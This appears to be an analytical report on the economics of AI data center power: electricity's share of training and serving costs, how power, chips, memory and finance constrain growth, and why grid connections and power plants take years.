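The two shares agree because both models' figures imply the same power draw per chip, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence. Dividing $1.42 by the cost per token gives the number of tokens a chip processes in an hour. Multiplying that by the joules per token gives the energy the chip uses in that hour, which is an average of about 1.8 kilowatts for both models. That much power costs 14 cents an hour, a tenth of $1.42, whatever model the chip is training.

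The estimate that electricity makes up a tenth of the cost may be a little high. Cottier and colleagues' assumptions imply that an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws only 1.05 kilowatts, which would make electricity about 6% of the cost.

Better software lowers cost and energy use together. Patel and Nishball found that improvements to Nvidia's software between January and December 2024 reduced the cost of training GPT-3 in 8-bit precision on the same H100s from 72 to 54.2 cents per million tokens. If the chips drew the same power throughout, the energy per token also fell by a quarter, and electricity's share of the cost didn't change.

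### Electricity per token in serving

The cost of serving is harder to estimate because the number of tokens a chip produces per hour varies widely. To write one token, a GPU has to fetch the parts of the model it needs from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Companies therefore batch requests, so that the chip fetches each part once and uses it for many users. If a step takes 20 milliseconds whether it serves one user or 50, a batch of one produces 50 tokens a second and a batch of 50 produces 2,500, at the same hourly cost and with only somewhat more power. However, very large batches slow each user's answer, and each user's text also takes up memory.

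*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports tests of Nvidia's B300, the successor to the chips in the GB200 racks, running DeepSeek R1, a 2025 Chinese model that anyone can download. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With basic software, each chip handled about 1,000 tokens a second. Using separate chips to read the prompts and write the answers, and spreading the model over many chips so that each could serve larger batches, raised this to about 8,000. Letting the model guess several tokens ahead raised it to 14,000.

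Nishball and colleagues put the total cost of the chip's rack version, the GB300, at about 70% above that of an H100. With the H100 at $1.42 an hour, the GB300 costs $2.41. The chip is rated at 1,400 watts. If chips get half of a site's electricity over a year, each one accounts for 2.8 kilowatts, which costs 22 cents an hour. The table is based on the assumption that the tests count both input and output tokens. The last two rows also use Smith and colleagues' assumption that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power.

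| Software and use | Total cost per million tokens | Electricity per million tokens | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens/s, always busy | 67 cents | 6.2 cents | 9% |
| 8,000 tokens/s, always busy | 8.4 cents | 0.8 cents | 9% |
| 14,000 tokens/s, always busy | 4.8 cents | 0.4 cents | 9% |
| 8,000 tokens/s, busy 60% of the time | 14 cents | 0.9 cents | 6% |
| 8,000 tokens/s, busy 20% of the time | 39 cents | 1.4 cents | 4% |

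Software changes the electricity used per token by a factor of 14 without changing electricity's share of the cost, but idle time lowers that share. A chip that sits idle 80% of the time uses nearly twice as much electricity per token as a busy one, but the total cost per token is almost five times as high because the owner pays for the chip and the building around the clock.

The figure of 2.8 kilowatts per chip is an estimate. At the ratio of 2.44 that Epoch AI uses for a site's peak, each chip would need 3.4 kilowatts, and electricity would be 11% of the cost of a busy chip.

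The electricity for an ordinary chatbot message costs very little. At Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a short message, the electricity for a million messages costs about $48.

### From cost to price

If a developer serves a model at a profit, electricity is a smaller share of the price customers pay than of the cost of serving them. With a gross margin *m* on serving, electricity's share of the price is its share of the cost multiplied by (1 − *m*).

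Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the first half of 2026, had a list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Few heavy users paid that much per token, because Opus rereads the same long text at every step when it works as an agent, and Anthropic charges only 50 cents per million for tokens whose processing it has stored. Nishball and colleagues used about 300 input tokens for every output token in their own work, and more than 90% of the input came from storage. They estimate an average price of 99 cents per million tokens.

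They also estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on serving rose from 38% to over 70% in early 2026. At a 70% margin, a million tokens sold for 99 cents cost about 30 cents to serve. If electricity were 9% of that cost, it would come to 2.7 cents, or less than 3% of the price. At the earlier 38% margin, it would have been nearly 6% of the price.

The benchmark suggests that electricity is an even smaller share of the price of open models, though the comparison is loose. Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs 95 cents per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. With the benchmark's mix of eight input tokens to one output token, the average price is $1.29 per million tokens. If Kimi needed as much electricity as DeepSeek R1 does at 8,000 tokens a second, electricity would be 0.6% of that price. The gap between the price and a cost of 8.4 cents is too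 wide to be all profit. Moonshot probably runs smaller batches than the benchmark to give users quick answers, and its chips must sometimes be idle.

Anthropic and OpenAI rent their computing, so their costs include the cloud company's profit, which lowers electricity's share. According to OpenAI, its computing capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, an average of about 1.1 GW if it grew at a steady percentage rate. At 70% of capacity and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the year would cost about $0.55 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which was therefore about $17 billion. Electricity would be about 3% of that budget, less than half its share for a company that owns its site.

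OpenAI is also an exception to the rule about prices. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Electricity was therefore under 2% of its spending but about 4% of its revenue. When a company sells below its full cost, electricity is a larger share of its revenue than of its expenses. However, much of OpenAI's spending went on future models, which current users weren't meant to pay for.

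Anthropic's revenue covers more of its costs. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports computing costs of $5.6 billion and revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. If electricity is also 3% of Anthropic's computing costs, it was between 1% and 2% of revenue.

In the third quarter, $5.0 billion of Anthropic's computing was under short-term contracts, which the company says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. A chip uses the same electricity under either kind of contract, so electricity's share of the cost falls when customers bid up chip rents.

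### How computing divides between final runs, experiments and serving

Final training runs get most of the public attention and use a small part of the computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with all the computing that three companies bought for research and development:

| Company and period | R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
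|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and other research. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock market filings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP each model needed, the speed that chips reach in practice and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without Hailuo 02, the share falls to 12%.

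These shares are far below what Cottier and colleagues assumed. They put the total computing for a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final training run, which makes the final run at least a quarter of the total. Part of the difference arises because a company's research budget also covers work unrelated to its next release. But the larger multiple implied by these shares is better for estimating what a leading developer spends on computing today. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar it spent on final training runs.

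Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving in 2025, though research had taken more the year before. Anthropic's figures for 2025 are $4.1 billion for research and training (60%) and $2.7 billion for serving (40%). If final training runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2025, they used about 5% of its total computing.

Dividing the rough figure of $0.55 billion for OpenAI's electricity that year in the same proportions gives around $275 million for serving, $250 million for experiments and other research, and less than $30 million for all the final runs. The amount for experiments is probably too high because, as Denain and Wu point out, chips sit idle between runs or after failed jobs. An idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power.

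The leading developers' computing isn't typical of all AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Smith and colleagues estimate that serving takes about two-thirds of the power used by all US AI servers, which is a better guide to how AI uses electricity from the grid.

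## How an input that is cheap can still limit growth

For a company that owns a large AI site, electricity is about 7% of yearly costs, so even doubling the price would hardly change its decision to build. But if the utility can't connect the site until 2030, $24 billion worth of servers and network equipment will earn nothing before then.

An input's share of total cost determines how much the total changes when the input's price changes. It is also a fair guide to how much the input matters, as long as buyers can get as much as they want at the going price, because they keep buying until one more unit is worth only what it costs. When nobody can supply more for several years, one more unit can be worth many times its price. Utilities mostly charge regulated rates and don't sell grid connections to the highest bidder, so the price of power doesn't rise to match, and buyers have to wait instead.

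### A model with three inputs

An AI data center needs power, chips and money in nearly fixed proportions. In Epoch AI's model of a typical site, one gigawatt of IT capacity takes about 547,000 GB200 chips (7,600 racks of 72) and $38 billion. What a company can build is the smallest of three amounts:

capacity built = min(power, chips / 547,000 per GW, money / $38 billion per GW)

Suppose a company has 0.5 GW of power for its IT equipment, enough chips (400,000) to use 0.73 GW, and enough money ($38 billion) to build 1 GW. It can build only 0.5 GW, which leaves about 126,000 chips idle. Power is the binding constraint, so another billion dollars would add no capacity. Another 100 megawatts would let the company switch on 55,000 of the idle chips, and the income from those chips would determine the shadow price of power, which is the value of one more unit. Once the site has 0.73 GW, chips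 become the binding constraint, and extra power is worth nothing until more chips arrive.

Electricity makes up 7% of this site's yearly cost, so doubling its price would raise that cost by 7% and leave the site's size at 0.5 GW. Halving the available power would halve the site's size, an effect that can't be predicted from electricity's share of the cost.

The ratio of power to chips can vary somewhat, because an operator short of power can run each chip below its rated power, which makes the chip slower but usually more efficient. Companies also try to order their inputs in matching amounts, so growth is often limited by whichever input falls behind the plan. The plan can also be wrong. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), AI developers often have to buy computing capacity before they know how much their customers will want. In April 2026, Anthropic's servers weren't keeping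 up with demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

### What scarce power is worth

The shadow price of electricity follows from what a site earns and what everything else costs. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, put the revenue of an AI cloud, a company that rents out AI chips, at $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. Epoch AI's site costs $7.9 billion a year without energy and uses 7.1 TWh. At the upper revenue figure, the most its owner could pay for electricity without losing money is

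($12 billion − $7.9 billion) / 7.1 billion kWh ≈ 58 cents per kWh

This is seven times the 8.34 cents that the model assumes. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Assumption | Highest affordable price per kWh |
|---|---|
| Revenue of $12 billion a year | 58 cents |
| Revenue of $10 billion a year | 30 cents |
| Servers and network last 7 years | 79 cents |
| Servers and network last 3 years | None: the site loses money even with free electricity |
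| The owner already has the chips | $1.40 |
| The owner already has the chips and the building | $1.65 |

A company that already owns the chips would pay more for electricity, because the chips cost the same whether or not they run. The site's revenue then has to cover only the building, staff and electricity. This assumes that the company can't sell the chips or use them elsewhere, but waiting for electricity is expensive in any case. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, $24 billion of hardware loses about $6.7 billion of its value in a year, more than ten times what the electricity to run it would have cost.

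The same distinction matters for claims about delay. Pandey and colleagues write that opening a 400 MW site six months early is worth billions. The extra revenue would be $2.4 billion at most. After all costs, the gain is about $1.9 billion if the company has already bought the chips and they are sitting idle, but only about $0.7 billion if it hasn't bought them yet, because it could spend the money on something else in the meantime.

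*The economics behind data center growth* (2025), from the consultancy CRA, estimates a much lower premium, with a hyperscaler paying almost 25% more for energy to open a year sooner. CRA assumes a capital cost of about $12 million per megawatt, plus $1 million a year to keep the technology current, while Epoch AI's site has $24 million of computing hardware per megawatt. CRA's figures look more like those for an ordinary data center than for one full of AI chips. The two estimates also measure different things, since 58 cents is a break-even price and CRA's 25% is the premium that opening one year sooner would justify.

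Companies' behavior suggests that the AI premium is well above 25%. According to Pandey and colleagues, generating electricity at the site often costs much more than buying it from the grid, but developers are ordering the generators anyway. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) also finds that speed determines which technology developers choose, despite the higher cost.

### What a gigawatt earns

Estimates of revenue per gigawatt rose sharply in 2026. The table compares the estimate from late 2025 with three from August 2026 in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026). The last column repeats the calculation above with the same $7.9 billion of other costs.

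| Use of the gigawatt | Revenue per year ($ billion) | Highest affordable price per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| An AI cloud rents it out (late 2025) | 10–12 | 30–58 cents |
| Microsoft rents it to OpenAI | 14 | 86 cents |
| SpaceX rents it out at a few months' notice | 30–50 | $3.10–5.90 |
| OpenAI or Anthropic sells access to its models by the token | over 100 | over $13 |

Only the first two rows describe the same kind of business, and the difference between them is small. In August, Ontiveros and colleagues still put the cost of renting a gigawatt of GB300 chips at about $12 billion a year, or $3 per chip-hour. The SpaceX price is for large amounts of computing that a customer can get within three to five months and cancel with 90 days' notice. The last row is the revenue of a model developer, which also has to pay for research and training.

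The $100 billion also comes from a simulation, in which Ontiveros and colleagues estimated how many tokens the chips would produce and multiplied by the prices that developers charge. Actual revenue is much lower. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's, scaled up to a year) had passed $25 billion by February, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's annualized revenue was over $47 billion in May. An analyst interviewed by Latitude Media put its capacity at about 1.5 GW at the end of 2025, and it surely had more by May, so it earned at most about $31 billion per gigawatt. Both companies use much of their computing for research, which brings in no immediate revenue. A gigawatt used only to serve paying customers would earn more than these averages, but reaching $100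 billion would still require high prices and few idle chips.

All the estimates in the table come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips, data centers and energy to the industry and its investors. The article with the $100 billion figure advertises the firm's simulator and gives a sales address. It also states that SpaceX would recover its construction costs in less than a year, but by the article's own figures ($50 billion to build a gigawatt, $30–50 billion in yearly rent) that would take at least a year, even before running costs. The $12 billion estimate is enough to show that power is worth far more than it costs, so that claim doesn't depend on the higher estimates.

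### Why efficiency is worth more when power is fixed

A site's revenue is its energy use, multiplied by the computation it gets per joule, multiplied by the price per unit of computation. An owner who can't get more power can raise revenue only by getting more computation from each joule or charging more for it.

Suppose a chip did the same work as a GB200 at the same price but used half the power. A company that can get all the power it wants would save 10–12% of its yearly cost through lower spending on electricity and on power and cooling equipment, or about $0.9 billion for each gigawatt of old chips it replaced. A company limited to one gigawatt would instead install twice as many chips. If the price of computing stayed the same, its revenue would rise from $12 billion to $24 billion, the extra hardware would cost $5.8 billion a year, and its profit would rise by about $6.2 billion.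 The improvement would be worth almost seven times as much to the second company, and a chipmaker could charge that company about 50% more per chip without leaving it worse off than before.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument to investors and customers in 2025. He said that power limits data centers, so a data center's revenue depends on its performance per watt. The reasoning is sound when power is in fact the limit, and it also serves Nvidia's interests, since the company charges high prices for efficient chips.

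Choosing the hardware that does the most computing per watt can be a mistake when something other than power is scarce. Suppose a rival's hardware costs half as much per gigawatt as Nvidia's but does 30% less computing. A site using the rival's hardware then earns $8.4 billion a year instead of $12 billion, and its profit is $2.8 billion instead of $3.5 billion, so a buyer short of power should choose Nvidia. But the rival's site costs $26 billion to build instead of $38 billion, which makes it the better choice for a buyer short of money, because each dollar invested returns 10.8 cents a year in profit instead of 9.2.

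### The chips Microsoft couldn't plug in

The best-known evidence that power was the binding constraint is a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in November 2025. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reported him as saying that Microsoft had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". The longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella* is more conditional. Asked about the chance of a computing surplus in the next two to three years, Nadella said that the biggest issue was power and the ability to build fast enough close to it, and that a company that couldn't do so might end up with idle chips.

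Nadella went on to call this "my problem today", and said Microsoft lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and everything else in place except the computers. A few days earlier, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, had told investors that the company had been short of space or power for its processors in the past few years, not of the processors themselves, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

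Microsoft caused part of the shortage itself. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a dramatic pause in its leasing of data centers in late 2024. Since a large site takes a year or more to build, a pause then would leave the company short of buildings around the time Nadella spoke. His remark is strong evidence about Microsoft in 2025 but weaker evidence about the whole industry. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, did claim that hyperscalers in general couldn't power the chips they already had. But it took much of its data center information from SemiAnalysis, so it isn't fully independent of the other estimates.

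A year later, Microsoft is still short of computing. After its July 2026 earnings call, Foley (2026) expected the limits on its cloud capacity to continue for the foreseeable future. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was giving chips to Copilot, its own AI assistant, before customers of its Azure cloud. It would only need to do this if working chips were scarce. In November, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reported that other companies had delivered capacity to Microsoft late. Later that month, Nadella said Microsoft would lease computing from SpaceX if any were available, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft CEO Nadella Says SpaceX Lease Depends on Available Capacity* (2026).

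These later reports describe a shortage of computing capacity that is ready to use, which could come from a lack of power, buildings or chips. They don't show that Microsoft still has chips it can't plug in, so it would be a mistake to quote the 2025 remark as a description of late 2026. By August, Microsoft had signed contracts for over 10 GW of data center capacity in 2026, by SemiAnalysis's count, though most of it won't arrive until late 2027 or 2028.

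### Chips and memory

An AI chip passes through several factories, any of which can run short of capacity. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the processors, which it prints on silicon wafers. Advanced packaging then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), placed beside it so that it can fetch data quickly.

In 2024 the shortage was in packaging and memory rather than wafers. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published that August, calculated that making two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that type of processor. Packaging was harder to expand because new plants need complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff. TSMC was on course to increase its output from about 15,000 packaged wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month at the end of 2024, and planned to expand packaging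 capacity by 60% a year through 2026. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was nearly sold out until 2026.

By 2026 the clearest sign of a shortage was the price of memory. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion on equipment and buildings in a year, about $25 billion of it because of higher prices for memory and other components. At Epoch AI's rates, $25 billion would buy a year's electricity for about 42 GW of IT capacity, roughly that of all the AI data centers in the world. Three companies supply most of the world's memory, and *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies credits them with unprecedented pricing power.

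A price rise this large shows that memory is scarce, but it doesn't prove that memory is scarcer than power. Memory makers can charge what buyers will pay, so a shortage raises their prices, while a power shortage makes a utility's customers wait longer to be connected. Comparing prices alone would therefore make power look more plentiful than it is.

Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, expects memory and processors to be the main limits by 2030. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of his views, quotes him as saying that "scaling power in the US will not be a problem" and puts the possible growth at 20 GW a year. But his colleague Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros says in the interview with Latitude Media that the grid isn't adding nearly enough power plants for the data centers that companies want to build. The two views are compatible if most of the new power comes from generators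 at the data centers, which Ontiveros expects developers to use.

### Finance

Money is the third term in the model, and in 2026 the large companies could still raise it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. According to Epoch AI, lenders have committed nearly $50 billion to it. Of that, $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, and $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity.

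Anthropic had no long record of profits, so its suppliers guaranteed much of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom, which helps Google make them, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loans. Google gives similar support for the buildings. The largest group of guaranteed loans carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%, partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. On $30 billion of debt, the difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to about $0.8 billion a year, more than the electricity bill for a gigawatt.

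Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading developers. That seems right for those backed by a company like Google or Broadcom, but smaller cloud companies have had more trouble raising money. CoreWeave, one of the largest, went from about 1.3 GW of contracted power at the end of 2024 to 3.5 GW, but Ontiveros told Latitude Media that it had added hardly any since the third quarter of 2025, when investors became less willing to buy its type of bond. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck in its account of a panel with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, all smaller cloud companies that one would expect to find capital scarce.

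The hyperscalers are also using up their own cash. Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash their businesses generate. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash by 23%, so spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, and Microsoft wouldn't reach it until 2028. These dates extend past trends and aren't forecasts. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

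Companies past the crossing point have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, and so far they have managed to do so. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Between January and July, Wall Street's forecast of AI capital spending in 2026 rose by half, from about $485 billion to $730 billion. That increase would have been unlikely if money had been the binding constraint.

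But financing could tighten much faster than the supply of power or chips. In Anthropic's case, Broadcom and Google guarantee debts for projects that bring them business. If Anthropic ran into trouble, both could owe money to lenders just as they lost that business, and lenders might also lend less to other AI companies.

### Epoch AI's 2024 ranking and what followed

Epoch AI's August 2024 study applied the rule of the smallest input to a single training run. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

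| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 GW) | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power at several linked sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip production | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Latency (steps that must follow one another) | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

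Considering the constraints together, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be possible. It expected power to limit the size of training runs first, and chip production second.

Such a run would be 5,000 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B's training run, which needed 27 MW, but it would need only about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 GW. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24.

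The study also called power "more malleable" than chip production. Many companies can build power plants, but only a few can make advanced chips. Even so, the study assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting, with a central estimate of 15% a year for all US data centers. Growth has been faster, according to Smith and colleagues, who put it at 22% for 2025 and 29% for 2026. Epoch AI reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 per year.

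AI used only about 8% of US data center capacity at the end of 2023, so its use could grow much faster than the 15% figure for total capacity. In Epoch AI's own 2024 model, AI's power capacity grew by 47% a year. A course page from Stanford therefore misuses the 15% figure by comparing it with 45% annual growth in chip production and concluding that energy is the binding constraint.

The study's forecast of relative costs has also been wrong so far. The forecast was that each dollar spent on chips would need twice as much power in 2030 as in 2024, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more efficient. An H100 cost about $18,000 per kilowatt at the time, counting cooling and the equipment around it. Foxconn's figure for Vera Rubin racks works out to $32,000 per kilowatt, so a dollar's worth of chips now needs a little over half as much power. Electricity has become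 a smaller part of the cost even as companies have struggled to get it.

Epoch AI has changed its view of power more than once. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that in April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW, and doubted only the 9 GW. By December, Epoch AI was arguing against that concern in a newsletter, listed in its *AI energy use*, on "why power is less of a bottleneck than you think".

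None of the constraints has stopped growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to late 2026. The 2024 study tested whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. Because capacity is growing more slowly than that, runs can keep up that pace only by using a larger share of it or lasting longer. Power was the first constraint to hold back at least one major company, as the study predicted, but memory is now a serious contender for the tightest constraint. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States already has the electricity its data centers need and that the difficulty is getting it to them.

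## Why connecting a data center to the grid takes years

A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), but getting 500 MW of grid power to it often takes four years or more. The extra time goes to interconnection, meaning the studies, equipment and approvals that a large user needs before connecting to the grid. Spending more shortens the wait only a little, because every developer in a region depends on the same utility, the same power lines and the same few equipment factories.

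### One 500 MW request from application to first power

Suppose a developer asks a utility for 500 MW, about as much as half a million American homes use. The times below are approximate and vary widely by utility. A site beside a substation with spare capacity can connect much sooner.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Load study | 6–18 months |
| Contract and financial guarantees | 3–6 months |
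| Transformers and high-voltage breakers | 2.5–4 years from the order |
| New substation and short lines | 1–2 years, mostly while the equipment is on order |
| New long-distance line, if the study calls for one | 5–10 years |
| Staged delivery | 1–4 years from first power to the full 500 MW |

The study, the contract and the equipment order have to be completed one after another. If the site needs no long-distance line, together they take a little over three years at best and about six at worst. CSIS reported waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

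In the load study, engineers add the data center's 500 MW to a computer model of the grid at its busiest hour. They then remove one line or transformer at a time and check that the rest can still carry the power. They also test what happens if the data center suddenly stops drawing power. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power after a fault on a power line, and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand almost at once. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines and wholesale electricity markets, has since set deadlines for data center reliability standards, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*.

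If the study finds an overload, it lists the network upgrades that would remove it. These can range from heavier wires on an existing line to a new line many miles long. The owner of a new line needs permits and land rights along the whole route.

The equipment is slow to arrive even when the route is short. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a 500 MW site might use five of 150 MW each, so that four can carry the load if one fails. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. For the transformers that power plants use, *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) puts the wait at three to four years, up from about 18 months. High-voltage breakers, the switches that cut off the current during a fault, cause similar delays.

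Before ordering any of this, the utility wants assurance that the customer will connect, because otherwise its other customers could end up paying for an unused substation. It may ask for a deposit, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the developer doesn't) or a take-or-pay contract, under which the developer pays for power whether it uses it or not. Switch, a data center company, arranged a letter-of-credit facility worth several billion dollars in 2026 for this purpose. Most of the obligations fall on the developer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that utilities often pay no penalty when they deliver late.

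The utility then delivers the power in stages, perhaps 100 MW in the first year and another 100 MW in each of the next four. The schedule can still slip. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because the equipment isn't available sooner. An AI cloud makes a profit of about $3.5 billion a year per gigawatt, so a two-year delay to 500 MW would cost it up to $3.5 billion.

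### Requests for data centers that may never exist

Applying for power costs little compared with building a data center, so developers often ask several utilities for power and build wherever they get it first. RTO Insider, a trade publication, quotes a former Google director's estimate that there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centers built.

The extra requests delay the real ones. Suppose a utility has 1,000 MW to spare and receives three requests for 500 MW each. It studies the third as if the first two will go ahead, and finds that the third needs a new line. If the first two developers then withdraw, the third project no longer needs the line, but the utility must redo the study, which delays the project further.

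Texas has the most extreme queue. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests to connect more than 410 GW of demand, over 87% of it for data centers. Texas has never used more than about 85 GW at once. Knuhtsen and colleagues judge that 311 GW of the requests are for data centers that won't be built.

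A Texas law passed in 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to prove that they control the site, to pay at least $100,000 for the interconnection study, and to accept power cuts in emergencies. Speculative applications began to slow after that. The $100,000 fee is trivial for a real 500 MW project, so the site requirement probably screens out more speculative applications than the fee does.

Even serious lists of projects include many that won't be built. Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW of planned US data centers at the end of 2025, but developers were actively working on only a third of the projects (Munis, 2026, *'A bend in the trajectory'*). They added just 25 GW in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before, which Wood Mackenzie attributes to companies concentrating on the projects they already have.

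### Why power plants are late too

New power lines help only if there is enough electricity to send through them at the busiest hours. Gas plants are the usual solution because they can run at any time, but large gas turbines now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that this delay has stretched the development of a gas plant from about two years to at least four. The most efficient type, the combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, can take six. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027. Between 2001 and 2005, developers completed over 220 GW, an average of 44 GW a year, according to CSIS. US electricity use then barely grew for almost two decades, and the industry adapted to that.

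Power plants have their own interconnection queue, but in the area served by PJM, the largest US grid operator, the main difficulty now comes after the queue. About 57 GW of proposed plants there have completed their studies and either signed connection agreements or received offers. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects after signing, including 13.5 GW of gas, mainly because permits were refused, equipment was late or financing fell through. Permitting accounted for 29% of schedule changes between January 2023 and January 2026, and equipment delays for 23%.

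### Maximum output and accredited capacity

A solar farm that can produce 100 MW at noon produces nothing on a winter evening, when demand may peak. Grid planners therefore give each type of plant an accredited capacity, the part of its maximum output that they count on when power is scarcest. PJM estimates how much one more megawatt of each type would reduce the risk of a shortage, including the risk that several plants fail together in extreme weather.

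For the year from June 2028, PJM requires 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for every megawatt of forecast peak demand, so a 500 MW data center needs 470 MW. The ratio is below one because PJM wants the maximum output of its plants to exceed peak demand by 20%, but counts only about 78% of that output, on average, as accredited capacity. The last column shows how much of each type is needed to supply the 470 MW. The ratings come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* and *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*.

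| Type of plant | Accredited share, 2028/29 | Accredited share, 2029/30 | Maximum output needed for a 500 MW data center, 2028/29 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% | 490 |
| Gas, combined cycle | 78% | 75% | 600 |
| Gas, simple turbine | 67% | 59% | 700 |
| Battery, 4 hours | 59% | 57% | 800 |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% | 1,380 |
| Solar that follows the sun | 10% | 7% | 4,700 |

Gas plants lose part of their rating because winter storms can interrupt their fuel supply. Solar's rating falls as developers build more of it, because all the panels produce at roughly the same hours and the remaining risk of shortages moves to after dark. The rating of four-hour batteries also falls as developers add more of them. Once a grid has enough to cover short shortages, another four-hour battery does little to help with the longer ones that remain.

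The ratings explain why a country can add a lot of generation and still run short. *US Grid Constraints* forecasts that developers in the United States will add over 20 GW each of solar and batteries a year, but that all new plants together will add only about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year after subtracting retired plants. It also forecasts 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 alone, with the country's spare accredited capacity turning negative by 2027.

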